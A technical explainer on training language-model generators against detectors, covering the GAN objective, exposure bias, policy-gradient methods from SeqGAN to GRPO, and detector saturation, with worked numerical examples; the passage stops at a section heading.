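# Training a Text Generator Against a Detector: Mode Collapse, Slow Convergence and Hyperparameter Sensitivity

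## The two-player game and why text complicates it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of machine-learning models that train against each other. The generator produces samples. The detector, which most papers call a "discriminator", receives a mixture of generated and real samples and estimates which source each came from. Training alternates between updating the detector to separate the two sources better and updating the generator so that the detector makes more mistakes. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tried it on small images of digits, faces and objects.

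For text, the generator is a language model and the real samples are reference text, which may be human writing, expert answers or a stronger model's responses. This kind of training has proved much harder with text than with images.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product:

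q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, T is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given". If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the text has probability 0.18.

The usual way to train such a model is likelihood training, also known as teacher forcing. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers the model learns, to raise the probability of the actual next token at each position in the reference text. It does this by minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability. The procedure is fairly dependable because it involves only one model and one quantity to minimise, and any adversarial method for text has to offer an advantage over it to be worth using.

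### The objective and the best detector

Write p(x) for the probability of text x in the reference source and q(x) for its probability under the generator. The detector D assigns each text a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is reference text. In this notation the objective of Goodfellow and colleagues is

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

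G is the generator, which determines q. E_p is an average over texts drawn from the reference source, E_q is an average over texts drawn from the generator, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is high when reference texts score near 1, the second when generated texts score near 0. Detector updates raise V and generator updates lower it. One side's gain is the other's loss, hence the vocabulary of games and players. (In the original image version the generator turns random noise z into an image G(z), and the second average runs over z. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, write it over generated texts, as here.)

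Now hold the generator fixed and ask what score a perfect detector would give to one particular text. That text contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V, and an unrestricted detector can choose D(x) separately for every text. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives p(x)(1 − D(x)) = q(x)D(x), and so

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is a maximum, because the contribution is concave in D(x).

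Suppose that only two texts exist, and that the generator has their frequencies the wrong way round:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability p | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Generator probability q | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best detector score D* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Density ratio p/q | 4 | 0.25 |

For text A the best score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and for text B it is 0.2. Rearranging the formula gives D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)) = p(x)/q(x), so the best detector's score can be used to compute the density ratio as well as to classify a text as real or fake. The density ratio is the factor by which a text is more common in the reference source than in the generator's output. For text A it is 4, and multiplying the generator's probability of 0.2 by 4 gives the reference probability of 0.8.

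The generator needs no direct access to p for this. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, points out that the generator learns about the data only through the detector, and suggests that the detector is in this respect more like a teacher than an adversary.

With two texts, a person could find the ratio by counting, but this is impossible with real text. One of the datasets that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used has a vocabulary of about 5,700 words and sentences of up to 50 words. That makes about 10¹⁸⁸ full-length word sequences possible, but the dataset contains only 300,000 sentences. The detector therefore has to be a neural network that generalises from a tiny sample, and like any classifier, it can overfit or underfit and get the ratio wrong.

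The game is at equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing alone. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best detector, V reaches its lowest possible value exactly when q equals p. Every text then scores 1/2 and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. In the example above, V starts at about −1.00, and the gap of 0.39 is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A score of 1/2 everywhere is a good sign only if the detector is strong, because a detector that has learned nothing also gives every text 1/2.

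They also proved that training reaches this point, but only under idealized conditions. Both models need enough capacity, the detector must reach its optimum before every generator update, and the update must change the probabilities q(x) directly. Real training changes network weights, which move many probabilities at once, and fully optimizing the detector each time would take too much computation. The practical algorithm takes k detector steps and then one generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 because it required the least computation. Alternating the updates matters because a generator trained to completion against the frozen detector in the example would produce text A every time, overshooting the target of 0.8.

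The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* acknowledged that there was no theoretical argument for or against the game converging when the players are deep networks. The gap remains in recent work on large language models. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) have one model play both roles and derive the same best detector and equilibrium, but they too assume unlimited capacity.

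### Why researchers wanted this for text

Researchers originally turned to the two-player game, despite its weak guarantees and the success of likelihood training, because likelihood training creates a mismatch between training and use called exposure bias. During training, the model always predicts from a reference prefix, meaning the true tokens up to that point. When it writes, it predicts from tokens it produced itself. A poor choice at the tenth token can put it in a context unlike anything in training, where another poor choice is more likely.

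In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) bound the damage using an existing result about models that imitate an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per token on reference prefixes. When the model writes a text of T tokens on its own, the total error lies between Tε, if mistakes do not cause further mistakes, and T²ε, in the worst case. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the total is between 1 and 100. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, reflects only ε, so it cannot show where in this range a model falls.

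They then measured how error accumulated in a small GPT-2 model, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each to a length of up to 512. Accumulated error grew nearly with the square of the length. It exceeded that of a model whose errors do not compound by 61% when the model always chose the most probable token, by 70% with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once, and by 39% with ordinary sampling. All three figures came from the same weights, so the rule for choosing tokens accounts for a good part of the effect. The "expert" was itself a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same corpus, so the shape of the curve is probably more reliable than the percentages.

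*Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that exposure bias is a lack of generalisation rather than a separate problem, since a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution by likelihood training alone. This is consistent with both of the bounds above, which are zero when ε = 0. But real models do make first mistakes, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that errors accumulated quickly in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from a larger model's reasoning and then had to continue from its own.

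The early remedies help explain how text generators came to be trained against a detector. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed choosing at random, at each token position during training, whether the model sees the true previous token or one it generated, and using generated tokens more often as training goes on. The target stays the real next token even when the prefix has drifted from the real text, so the model may learn to continue a sentence with a word that no longer fits. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) called scheduled sampling a treatment of symptoms.

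*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) instead had the model write a whole sequence and trained it on a score for the result. This removes the mismatch but requires a way to score sequences. Machine translation can use BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observed in *SeqGAN* that poems and chatbot replies have no obvious equivalent. They therefore learned the score by training a detector on real and generated sequences. The generator then trains on its own output throughout, so exposure bias in the strict sense does not arise.

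On-policy distillation is now a non-adversarial alternative to GANs. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it, a smaller "student" model writes text, and a teacher model supplies the right probabilities for each next token, given the prefixes the student produced. When a teacher's probabilities are available, exposure bias is a weak reason to use a GAN. However, many of the strongest models return only text. For these models, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replace the missing probabilities with a detector that compares student and teacher responses.

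### What is different about tokens

An image generator outputs a grid of numbers. The detector is a differentiable function of those numbers, so its derivatives give the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to raise the score. The chain rule extends these derivatives back to the generator's weights, so training has a direction in which to adjust the weights as well as a score.

With text, the chain breaks when a token is drawn. Say a model gives "warm" a probability of 0.51 and "cold" 0.49, and a small change in the weights shifts these to 0.52 and 0.48. The probabilities change smoothly, but with the same random draw, the sampled word stays the same 99 times in 100 and switches from "cold" to "warm" the remaining time. No word lies one hundredth of the way between them. Yu and colleagues made the same point about the detector's feedback, which can indicate a slight change to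 the output when the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to it.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* listed three ways around the obstacle. The generator can output continuous word vectors that a later step converts into words. It can replace the hard choice of a token with a weighted blend during training, as the Gumbel-softmax method does. Or it can use the policy gradient, which keeps the sampled text as it is and treats the detector's score as a reward. This works because the average score over all the texts a model might write changes smoothly with the model's weights. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that blending gives steadier but biased estimates of the direction of improvement, while policy gradient estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Chi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use policy gradients for large language models.

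Text length adds another difficulty because the detector in SeqGAN scores only finished texts, and that score does not show which token choices were good. To estimate the value of a single choice, Yu and colleagues have the generator complete the text several times from that point and average the detector's scores. Averaging reduces the noise but requires generating many extra texts.

### Three uses of the game

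Papers that describe the same game can want different things from it, and a failure that ruins one project may hardly matter to another.

The generator is often the model people will use, so a loss of variety in its output is a defect in the final product. For example, Chi and colleagues train open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to answer like GPT-5-Chat, and their algorithm returns only the student, which is the generator.

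In other work, the goal is to produce a detector. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) alternates updates to an attacker and a detector to make detection of machine-generated text more robust when labelled examples are few. The attacker isn't needed after training, but the variety of its output still matters, because a detector trained against one narrow style may miss others.

In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) play the game without training any weights. They build both players from commercial language models and use further model calls to rewrite the players' instructions after a round. They say they designed this symbolic approach to ease some of the numerical difficulties, but acknowledge that their framework may still suffer from mode collapse, slow convergence and sensitivity to hyperparameters.

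Slow convergence often comes from saturation, in which the detector separates generated text from reference text so easily that all generated texts score close to zero, and the scores no longer indicate which of them are better. In mode collapse, the generator's output narrows to a small part of what the reference text contains. Cycling occurs when each model's update undoes the other's progress, so the generator moves from one kind of output to another without settling. Hyperparameter sensitivity means that a run succeeds or fails depending on settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rates or the number of detector updates per generator update.

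## How the detector's verdict changes the generator

Sampling a token breaks the chain of derivatives between the detector and the generator's weights, so researchers needed another way to turn the detector's score into a change to those weights. The oldest method is the policy gradient, which current systems still use in a refined form. Its simplest version is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

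### The policy gradient

Let R(x) be the detector's score for text x, and keep the detector fixed while the generator updates. The quantity to raise is the average score over the texts that the generator writes:

J(θ) = Σ q_θ(x) R(x)

Here θ stands for the generator's weights, and the sum runs over all possible texts. Only q depends on the weights, so the gradient of J (its derivatives with respect to all the weights) is Σ R(x) ∇q_θ(x). No computer can add up that many terms. But ∇log q equals ∇q / q, so q ∇log q can take the place of ∇q:

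∇J = Σ q_θ(x) R(x) ∇log q_θ(x) = E_q[R(x) ∇log q_θ(x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own texts, which a program can estimate from a handful of samples.

Likelihood training would also move the weights in the direction ∇log q_θ(x) if x were a reference text. REINFORCE is therefore likelihood training on the generator's own output, with each text's step multiplied by its score. The formula contains no derivative of R, so it works even though the detector takes hard tokens as input.

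The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be badly off. Take the two-text example again, where the generator writes text A with probability 0.2 and text B with probability 0.8, and the best detector scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose one weight θ sets these probabilities, with q(A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇log q is 0.8 for text A and −0.2 for text B. On average, one draw in five is text A and gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The other four are text B, and each gives 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. The average is the true gradient, 0.096, which favours text A. Yet four updates in five push the generator the wrong way, towards text B, because text B's score is above zero.

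Subtracting a baseline b from every score reduces this problem. With the generator's average score of 0.32 as the baseline, text A gives 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384 and text B gives −0.12 × (−0.2) = 0.024. Both values are positive, so either draw now makes the higher-scoring text A more likely. The average is still 0.096, but the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.27 to 0.14. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled text never changes the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so b · Σ ∇q = b · ∇(Σ q) = 0.

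Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance of the REINFORCE gradient estimator grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the sample, which makes the estimator slow to converge. A text of 500 tokens contains 500 random choices, and plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradients of all of them by the same score.

### SeqGAN and unfinished sentences

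SeqGAN gives each token its own score by averaging over completions of the text. With N completions of the first t tokens in a text of length T, Yu and colleagues define that score as

Q(x₁…x_t) = (1/N) Σ D(x₁…x_t + completion n), for t < T

For the last token, Q is D(x). The update sums Q(x₁…x_t) ∇log q(x_t | x₁…x_t₋₁) over the positions. A token that tends to lead to convincing sentences therefore gets more weight than one that does not, even if this particular sentence was unconvincing.

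If the generator writes 16 of these completions, or rollouts, per position, training on a 20-token text takes 304 rollouts with a total of 3,040 tokens. The number of rollout tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

Yu and colleagues warmed up the generator with likelihood training, then trained the detector on its output before alternating between the two. To measure the result exactly, they used a randomly initialised network to stand in for a source of real text. This network produced 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens and later assigned a probability to each sequence the trained generator produced. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 9.04 for likelihood training, 8.95 for a policy gradient on BLEU and 8.74 for SeqGAN. In a test on Chinese poems, 70 experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% for likelihood training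 and 60% for real poems.

The score on artificial text is evidence of quality but doesn't measure variety. It averages over generated sequences only, so a generator that repeated one very probable sequence would score well.

SeqGAN's published update rule also subtracts no baseline. Because D is between 0 and 1, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled token, and the useful information is in the differences between these pushes. When D saturates, all the pushes shrink towards zero.

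### Rewards that compare texts

Three methods from 2017 tried to fix this by changing the reward. They are now mainly of historical interest, but current practice uses some of the same ideas.

*Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced MaliGAN, which replaces D with r = D/(1 − D). For the best possible detector, r equals the density ratio p/q. The samples all come from the generator, but because q · (p/q) = p, weighting them by p/q gives the same average update as likelihood training on reference text.

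The ratios vary wildly, so MaliGAN divides each by the sum over the batch of m texts and subtracts a baseline:

weight of text i = r_i / (r₁ + … + r_m) − b

Suppose the detector gives four texts scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. As raw rewards these would barely move the generator. Their shares of the total ratio are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and with b = 1/4 the weights become −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The batch now has winners and losers although the detector rejected all of it. (Che and colleagues write that the weights sum to zero at b = 1. That is true if one divides by the batch's mean ratio. With the sum, as in their printed formula, the matching baseline is 1/m.)

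A single text with a huge ratio can still take nearly all the weight in a batch. The full version of MaliGAN therefore keeps the first N words of a reference sentence, samples several endings, and compares only endings that share a beginning. N shrinks as training proceeds. On sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, this version reached a perplexity of 123.8, against 125.3 for the basic version and 138.2 for likelihood training. Most of the gain came from the new weights. Because rollouts take so much computation, Che and colleagues removed every training sentence longer than 35 words.

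RankGAN replaced the classifier with a ranker. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, had a network turn each sentence into a vector and measured its cosine similarity, sim, to a human-written reference sentence u. The reward for sentence x is its share in a comparison set:

score(x) = exp(γ · sim(x, u)) / Σ exp(γ · sim(x′, u))

The sum runs over x and the sentences it is compared with, γ controls how sharply the score favours the best match, and the final reward averages over several references. The generator's reward rises when its sentence ranks above human ones. In the experiment on artificial text, the comparison set held only one real and one generated sentence. The formula still usefully limits how low the reward can fall. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the reward with two sentences and γ = 1 never drops below about 0.12, whereas a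 classifier's score can be arbitrarily close to zero. RankGAN scored 8.25 on SeqGAN's artificial test, compared with SeqGAN's 8.74.

*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes LeakGAN, which gives the generator access to the detector's internals. At every step, the detector computes a vector of features for the unfinished text. A "Manager" network turns this vector into a goal, and a "Worker" network combines the goal with the words so far to choose the next word. The generator therefore gets guidance at each token as well as a score at the end. However, it still needs the detector's feature extractor to write text after training.

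Guo and colleagues also replaced raw scores with ranks. In a batch of B texts, the text ranked k-th receives the reward σ(12 · (0.5 − k/B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With four texts, the rewards are about 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002, whether the detector's scores were far apart or nearly equal. This fixes the mean and variance of the rewards and prevents them from vanishing, but it discards the size of the differences between scores.

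On the artificial test with 40-token sequences, SeqGAN scored 10.31, hardly better than likelihood training at 10.41 (lower is better). LeakGAN reached 7.19, and real sequences scored 4.07. LeakGAN was already ahead after warm-up, before any adversarial training, so a good part of its advantage comes from its architecture.

### Continuous relaxation

Blending tokens, as the Gumbel-softmax method does, avoids the policy gradient altogether. Jang and colleagues start from a trick for sampling. Add independent random noise g_i from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability π_i, and take the token with the largest sum. The result is an exact draw from the original probabilities. They then replace "take the largest" with a soft version:

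y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The y_i are positive and sum to 1, so they act as weights in a blend of tokens. The temperature τ sets how close the blend is to a single token.

If "warm" has a probability of 0.51 and "cold" 0.49, and the noise is 0.3 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold", the blend is 56% "warm" and 44% "cold" at τ = 1, and 92% "warm" and 8% "cold" at τ = 0.1. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the noise does not interfere because it does not depend on the weights.

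The bias arises because the detector's derivative describes how to improve a blended text, such as one whose third word is 56% "warm", which the generator will never write in use. Lowering τ shrinks this mismatch but makes the gradients erratic. With two tokens, the derivative of the blend with respect to the log-odds is y(1 − y)/τ. At τ = 0.1, it can reach 2.5 when the tokens are nearly tied, and it is nearly zero when one is well ahead. Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero.

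A "straight-through" version draws a hard token for the detector and uses the blend only to compute derivatives. The detector then gets normal text as input. If it received blends, it could use them alone to tell generated text from reference text, which contains none. However, the derivative still belongs to a different function from the one that produced the score.

Relaxation clearly did better in the original experiments. When networks with categorical variables predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit, the loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with REINFORCE. These numbers are weak evidence about text, because each layer had 20 variables with ten options each, while a language model samples from thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a row.

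### Group-relative policy optimisation

Policy gradients came back into use with large language models, at first through proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO uses a learned baseline, in which an additional copy of the model predicts the future reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) pointed out that this copy takes a lot of memory and computation, and is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. The paper's replacement for PPO, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is now the usual choice.

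GRPO samples G texts from the same prompt, scores them as R₁, …, R_G, and computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token in a text gets the same advantage. The other texts in the reward group provide the baseline, so no rollouts or second network are needed. For example, if four texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The standard deviation is √((0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4) = 0.224. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update lowers the probability of the first two texts and raises that of the other two, and it weights the first and last texts three times as heavily as the middle two.

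The quantity to maximise, averaged over tokens and texts, is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the text was sampled. Clipping limits how far one batch of texts can move the generator. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping matters only if the trainer takes several steps on the same texts. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, so ρ was 1 and clipping had no effect.

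The KL term penalizes the generator for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the generator as it was before this training. For each token, GRPO estimates the term as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability divided by the generator's. If the two probabilities are equal, the estimate is zero. If the generator has doubled a token's probability, u is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* set β, the weight on the KL term, to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question.

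*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) omits the penalty when training on maths problems, where a rule checks the answer. It explains that the penalty is usual with a learned reward because the reward model is accurate only near the texts it was trained on. A detector is also a learned reward, but adversarial co-training eases this concern somewhat because the detector keeps training on the generator's new output.

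*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a detector's scores update the generator, or student, in a form of generative adversarial distillation. The student writes eight responses to a prompt. The detector, trained on pairs to score the teacher's response above the student's, gives each one an unbounded score. GRPO turns the eight scores into advantages and updates the student, with clipping and a KL penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that the optimal score is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the constant, so a prompt on which all responses score badly does not distort the update.

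### What dividing by the spread does

Subtracting the mean doesn't change what the training optimises, but dividing by the standard deviation does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean is the same as subtracting the average of the other texts' scores, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

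Suppose the detector's scores contain errors of +0.04, −0.01, −0.03 and 0. The table adds these errors to the scores in the group above and to those in a second group with the same mean but a tenth of the spread.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide group, true scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Advantages without errors | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantages with errors | −1.24 | −0.53 | 0.34 | 1.44 |
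| Narrow group, true scores | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Advantages without errors | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantages with errors | 0.47 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 1.41 |

Without errors, the two groups produce identical updates. With errors, the wide group's advantages hardly change, but in the narrow group the worst text gets a positive advantage and the second-best gets a strongly negative one. These wrong advantages still update the generator at full strength. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives the general rule that the minimum variance of the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. If the rewards have a tenth of the spread, their variance is a hundredth as large, so the same amount of noise makes the minimum gradient variance 100 times higher.

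Without the division, the narrow group's advantages would be 0.01, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.03. The signs would still be wrong for texts 1 and 3, but the advantages would be only about a tenth as large as those of the wide group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses a compromise, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch consisted of these two noisy groups, the narrow group's advantages would be 0.07, −0.13, −0.13 and 0.20.

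*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and slightly increased the number of distinct answers on a test of variety. It made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The reward model stayed fixed, so the result applies to a changing detector only by analogy. However, a detector's scores are much more like a reward model's than like a maths checker's.

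The division is useful, however, when a detector's scores are close together but reliable. It restores an update that would otherwise be tiny, as MaliGAN's shares and LeakGAN's ranks did. But it enlarges small differences whether they are reliable or noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two texts in a group, the division preserves only the sign of the difference. If all scores are equal, there is no update.

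The division also changes how much each prompt counts. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes it as favouring prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Under Bay and Yearick's formula for right-or-wrong rewards, other things equal, a group of eight answers split seven to one gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% as large without it. The division therefore gives lopsided groups more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split ones.

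GRPO also has a bias towards long bad texts. It averages over the tokens of each text before averaging over texts, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token text and −0.0025 in a 400-token text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO that removed both the token averaging within each text and the division by the standard deviation, and wrong answers became substantially shorter.

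### What each route costs

| Route | Variance | Bias | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | High, and higher for longer texts | None for a fixed detector | One text and one score per sample |
| SeqGAN | Lower, through averaging over rollouts | None if the current generator writes the rollouts | Often hundreds of extra completions per text |
| MaliGAN | Lower, but one large ratio can dominate a batch | Some, from small batches and an imperfect detector | Little extra; the full version adds rollouts |
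| RankGAN and LeakGAN | LeakGAN fixes the reward variance in each batch | The reward reflects relative standing, not the original score | Rollouts, plus comparison sentences or detector features |
| Gumbel-softmax | Low at high temperature, high at low temperature | The gradient belongs to blended text | No rollouts, but derivatives through the detector and every token |
| GRPO | Moderate, but high when a group's scores are close | The divisions reweight prompts and favour long bad texts | Several full texts per prompt, no value network |

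GRPO is practical for large models because it needs neither a second network nor hundreds of rollouts per text. The tradeoff is that, unlike SeqGAN, it doesn't try to identify which tokens were responsible for a score.

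## Slow convergence when the detector separates the texts too easily

Once a detector saturates, it gives better and worse generated texts nearly the same score, so the generator improves slowly or not at all. The theory of the two-player game assumes the best possible detector at every step, but in practice a stronger detector has often made the generator learn more slowly.

### The original loss and its replacement

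In the original game, the generator lowers the average of log(1 − D) over its own samples. Most detectors first compute a raw score s and then turn it into a probability, D = σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). The slope of the generator's loss with respect to the raw score is

d/ds log(1 − D) = −D

The slope has size 0.5 for a sample with D = 0.5, and 0.01 for one with D = 0.01, so it is smallest when the generator's samples are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this happens early in training, when generated samples look nothing like the data, and proposed that the generator raise log D instead. The slope of log D is 1 − D, or 0.99 for the sample with D = 0.01. This "non-saturating" loss has the same equilibrium as the original.

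Policy gradients treat the detector's score, D, as a reward and never use its slope, but the choice of loss still matters. Suppose the detector gives two texts scores of 0.001 and 0.004. With D as the reward, the rewards differ by 0.003. With log D, they differ by 1.39, the logarithm of 4. This larger gap is useful to the generator, provided that it reflects a real difference between the texts and not an error by the detector. Detector training does little to correct an error of this size, because the detector's own loss on a generated text, −log(1 − D), also changes by only 0.003 between the two scores.

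### When two distributions barely overlap

The new loss did not make training reliable. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) investigated why, under either loss, generator updates get worse as the detector gets better. In theory, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sources can be calculated from the loss of a fully trained detector. In their experiments, the detector's error went to zero, which meant the divergence was at its maximum.

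Their explanation is geometric. An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into many more pixel values, so its images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces generally meet in a negligible set of points, just as two curves drawn on paper cross only at isolated points. A perfect detector can then equal 1 on almost all of one surface and 0 on almost all of the other, and be constant around nearly every point. Where the detector is constant, it has no slope to show how the pixels should change. This holds however close together the surfaces are.

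For the original loss, Arjovsky and Bottou proved that

size of the generator's gradient < M · ε/(1 − ε)

Here ε bounds how far the trained detector's values and slopes are from a perfect detector's, and M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. The bound is 0.11M with ε = 0.1 and 0.001M with ε = 0.001, so the experimenter must choose between an inaccurate detector and a vanishing gradient.

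In one experiment, researchers trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes over the data, then froze the generator and trained a new detector from scratch. The detector's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples were very good. The generator's gradient under the original GAN loss shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 detector steps.

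Under the log D loss, the gradient instead grew and became noisier, and updates that used it made the samples clearly worse. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if the errors in the detector's values and slopes are independent random noise, the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. They admitted that the independence assumption is too strong, but the gradient did grow in the experiment except where the GAN had already converged. They suggested adding noise to both sources so that they overlap, or using the Wasserstein distance, which shrinks steadily as the surfaces approach each other. Noise can't be added directly to tokens in the same way, because a word can't be changed slightly.

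The geometric argument doesn't apply literally to text either, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero and could therefore in principle write anything in the reference source. The overlap can still be negligible, because small differences between the token probabilities multiply over the length of a text. Suppose the reference source gives each token of a typical generated text 0.95 times the probability that the generator gives it. Over 20 tokens the density ratio is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, and the best detector's score is 0.26. Over 200 tokens the ratio and the score are both about 0.000035. A generator that is slightly wrong at each token can be very easy to detect over a few paragraphs.

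### Sparse reward in early text GANs

In *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2018) described how a text GAN's generator nearly stops updating when the detector is much stronger, because generated samples get almost no reward. They trained on 2,216 Chinese records from a hospital's respiratory department and tried the reward rescalings from MaliGAN and LeakGAN. With a recurrent detector, the generator's average loss on unseen records (lower is better) was 5.96 with MaliGAN's ratio and 6.12 with LeakGAN's ranks, compared with 6.21 for likelihood training. A convolutional detector with MaliGAN's ratio reached 5.78, and SeqGAN without rescaling reached 5.97. Because the dataset is so small, these differences are weak evidence about which rescaling is best.

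Using a weaker detector does not necessarily solve the problem. In the same experiment, Guan and colleagues also tried fastText, a linear classifier that averages word vectors, but its rewards were so misleading that generator training failed.

Rescaling keeps the comparison with reference text and changes only the numbers. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, changed the comparison itself. Their generator earned a reward for beating its own earlier samples, which is possible even when all of its texts are far worse than real ones. The detector read two texts and predicted whether the first was better than, worse than or indistinguishable from the second. The reward was

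reward = w₊ · P(better) + w₋ · P(worse)

with w₊ positive, w₋ negative and no credit for a tie. With weights of 1 and −1, for example, a text with a 50% chance of being better and a 20% chance of being worse earns 0.3. The comparison texts came from a store of samples from recent training steps. As training went on, Zhou and colleagues reduced the reward for improvement and increased the penalty for getting worse.

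In this detector's training data, a real text counted as "better" than a generated one, and two texts from the same source counted as "indistinguishable". A detector that learned these labels perfectly would label every pair of generated texts "indistinguishable", so the generator would never receive a reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore added pairs in which a sample from late in the generator's warm-up counted as better than one from early in it.

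On SeqGAN's artificial test with 20-token sequences, Zhou and colleagues' method scored 7.71, compared with 8.42 for RankGAN, 8.63 for SeqGAN, 8.74 for MaliGAN and 9.05 for likelihood training (lower is better). It also learned faster than the other GANs. The scores are averages over five runs, but Zhou and colleagues tuned the reward weights on this same task, which probably makes their method look somewhat better than it is. The experiment is now of historical interest because the generator was a single-layer recurrent network, but the difficulty with ties has returned in training large language models.

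### Why a pairwise loss favours flat groups

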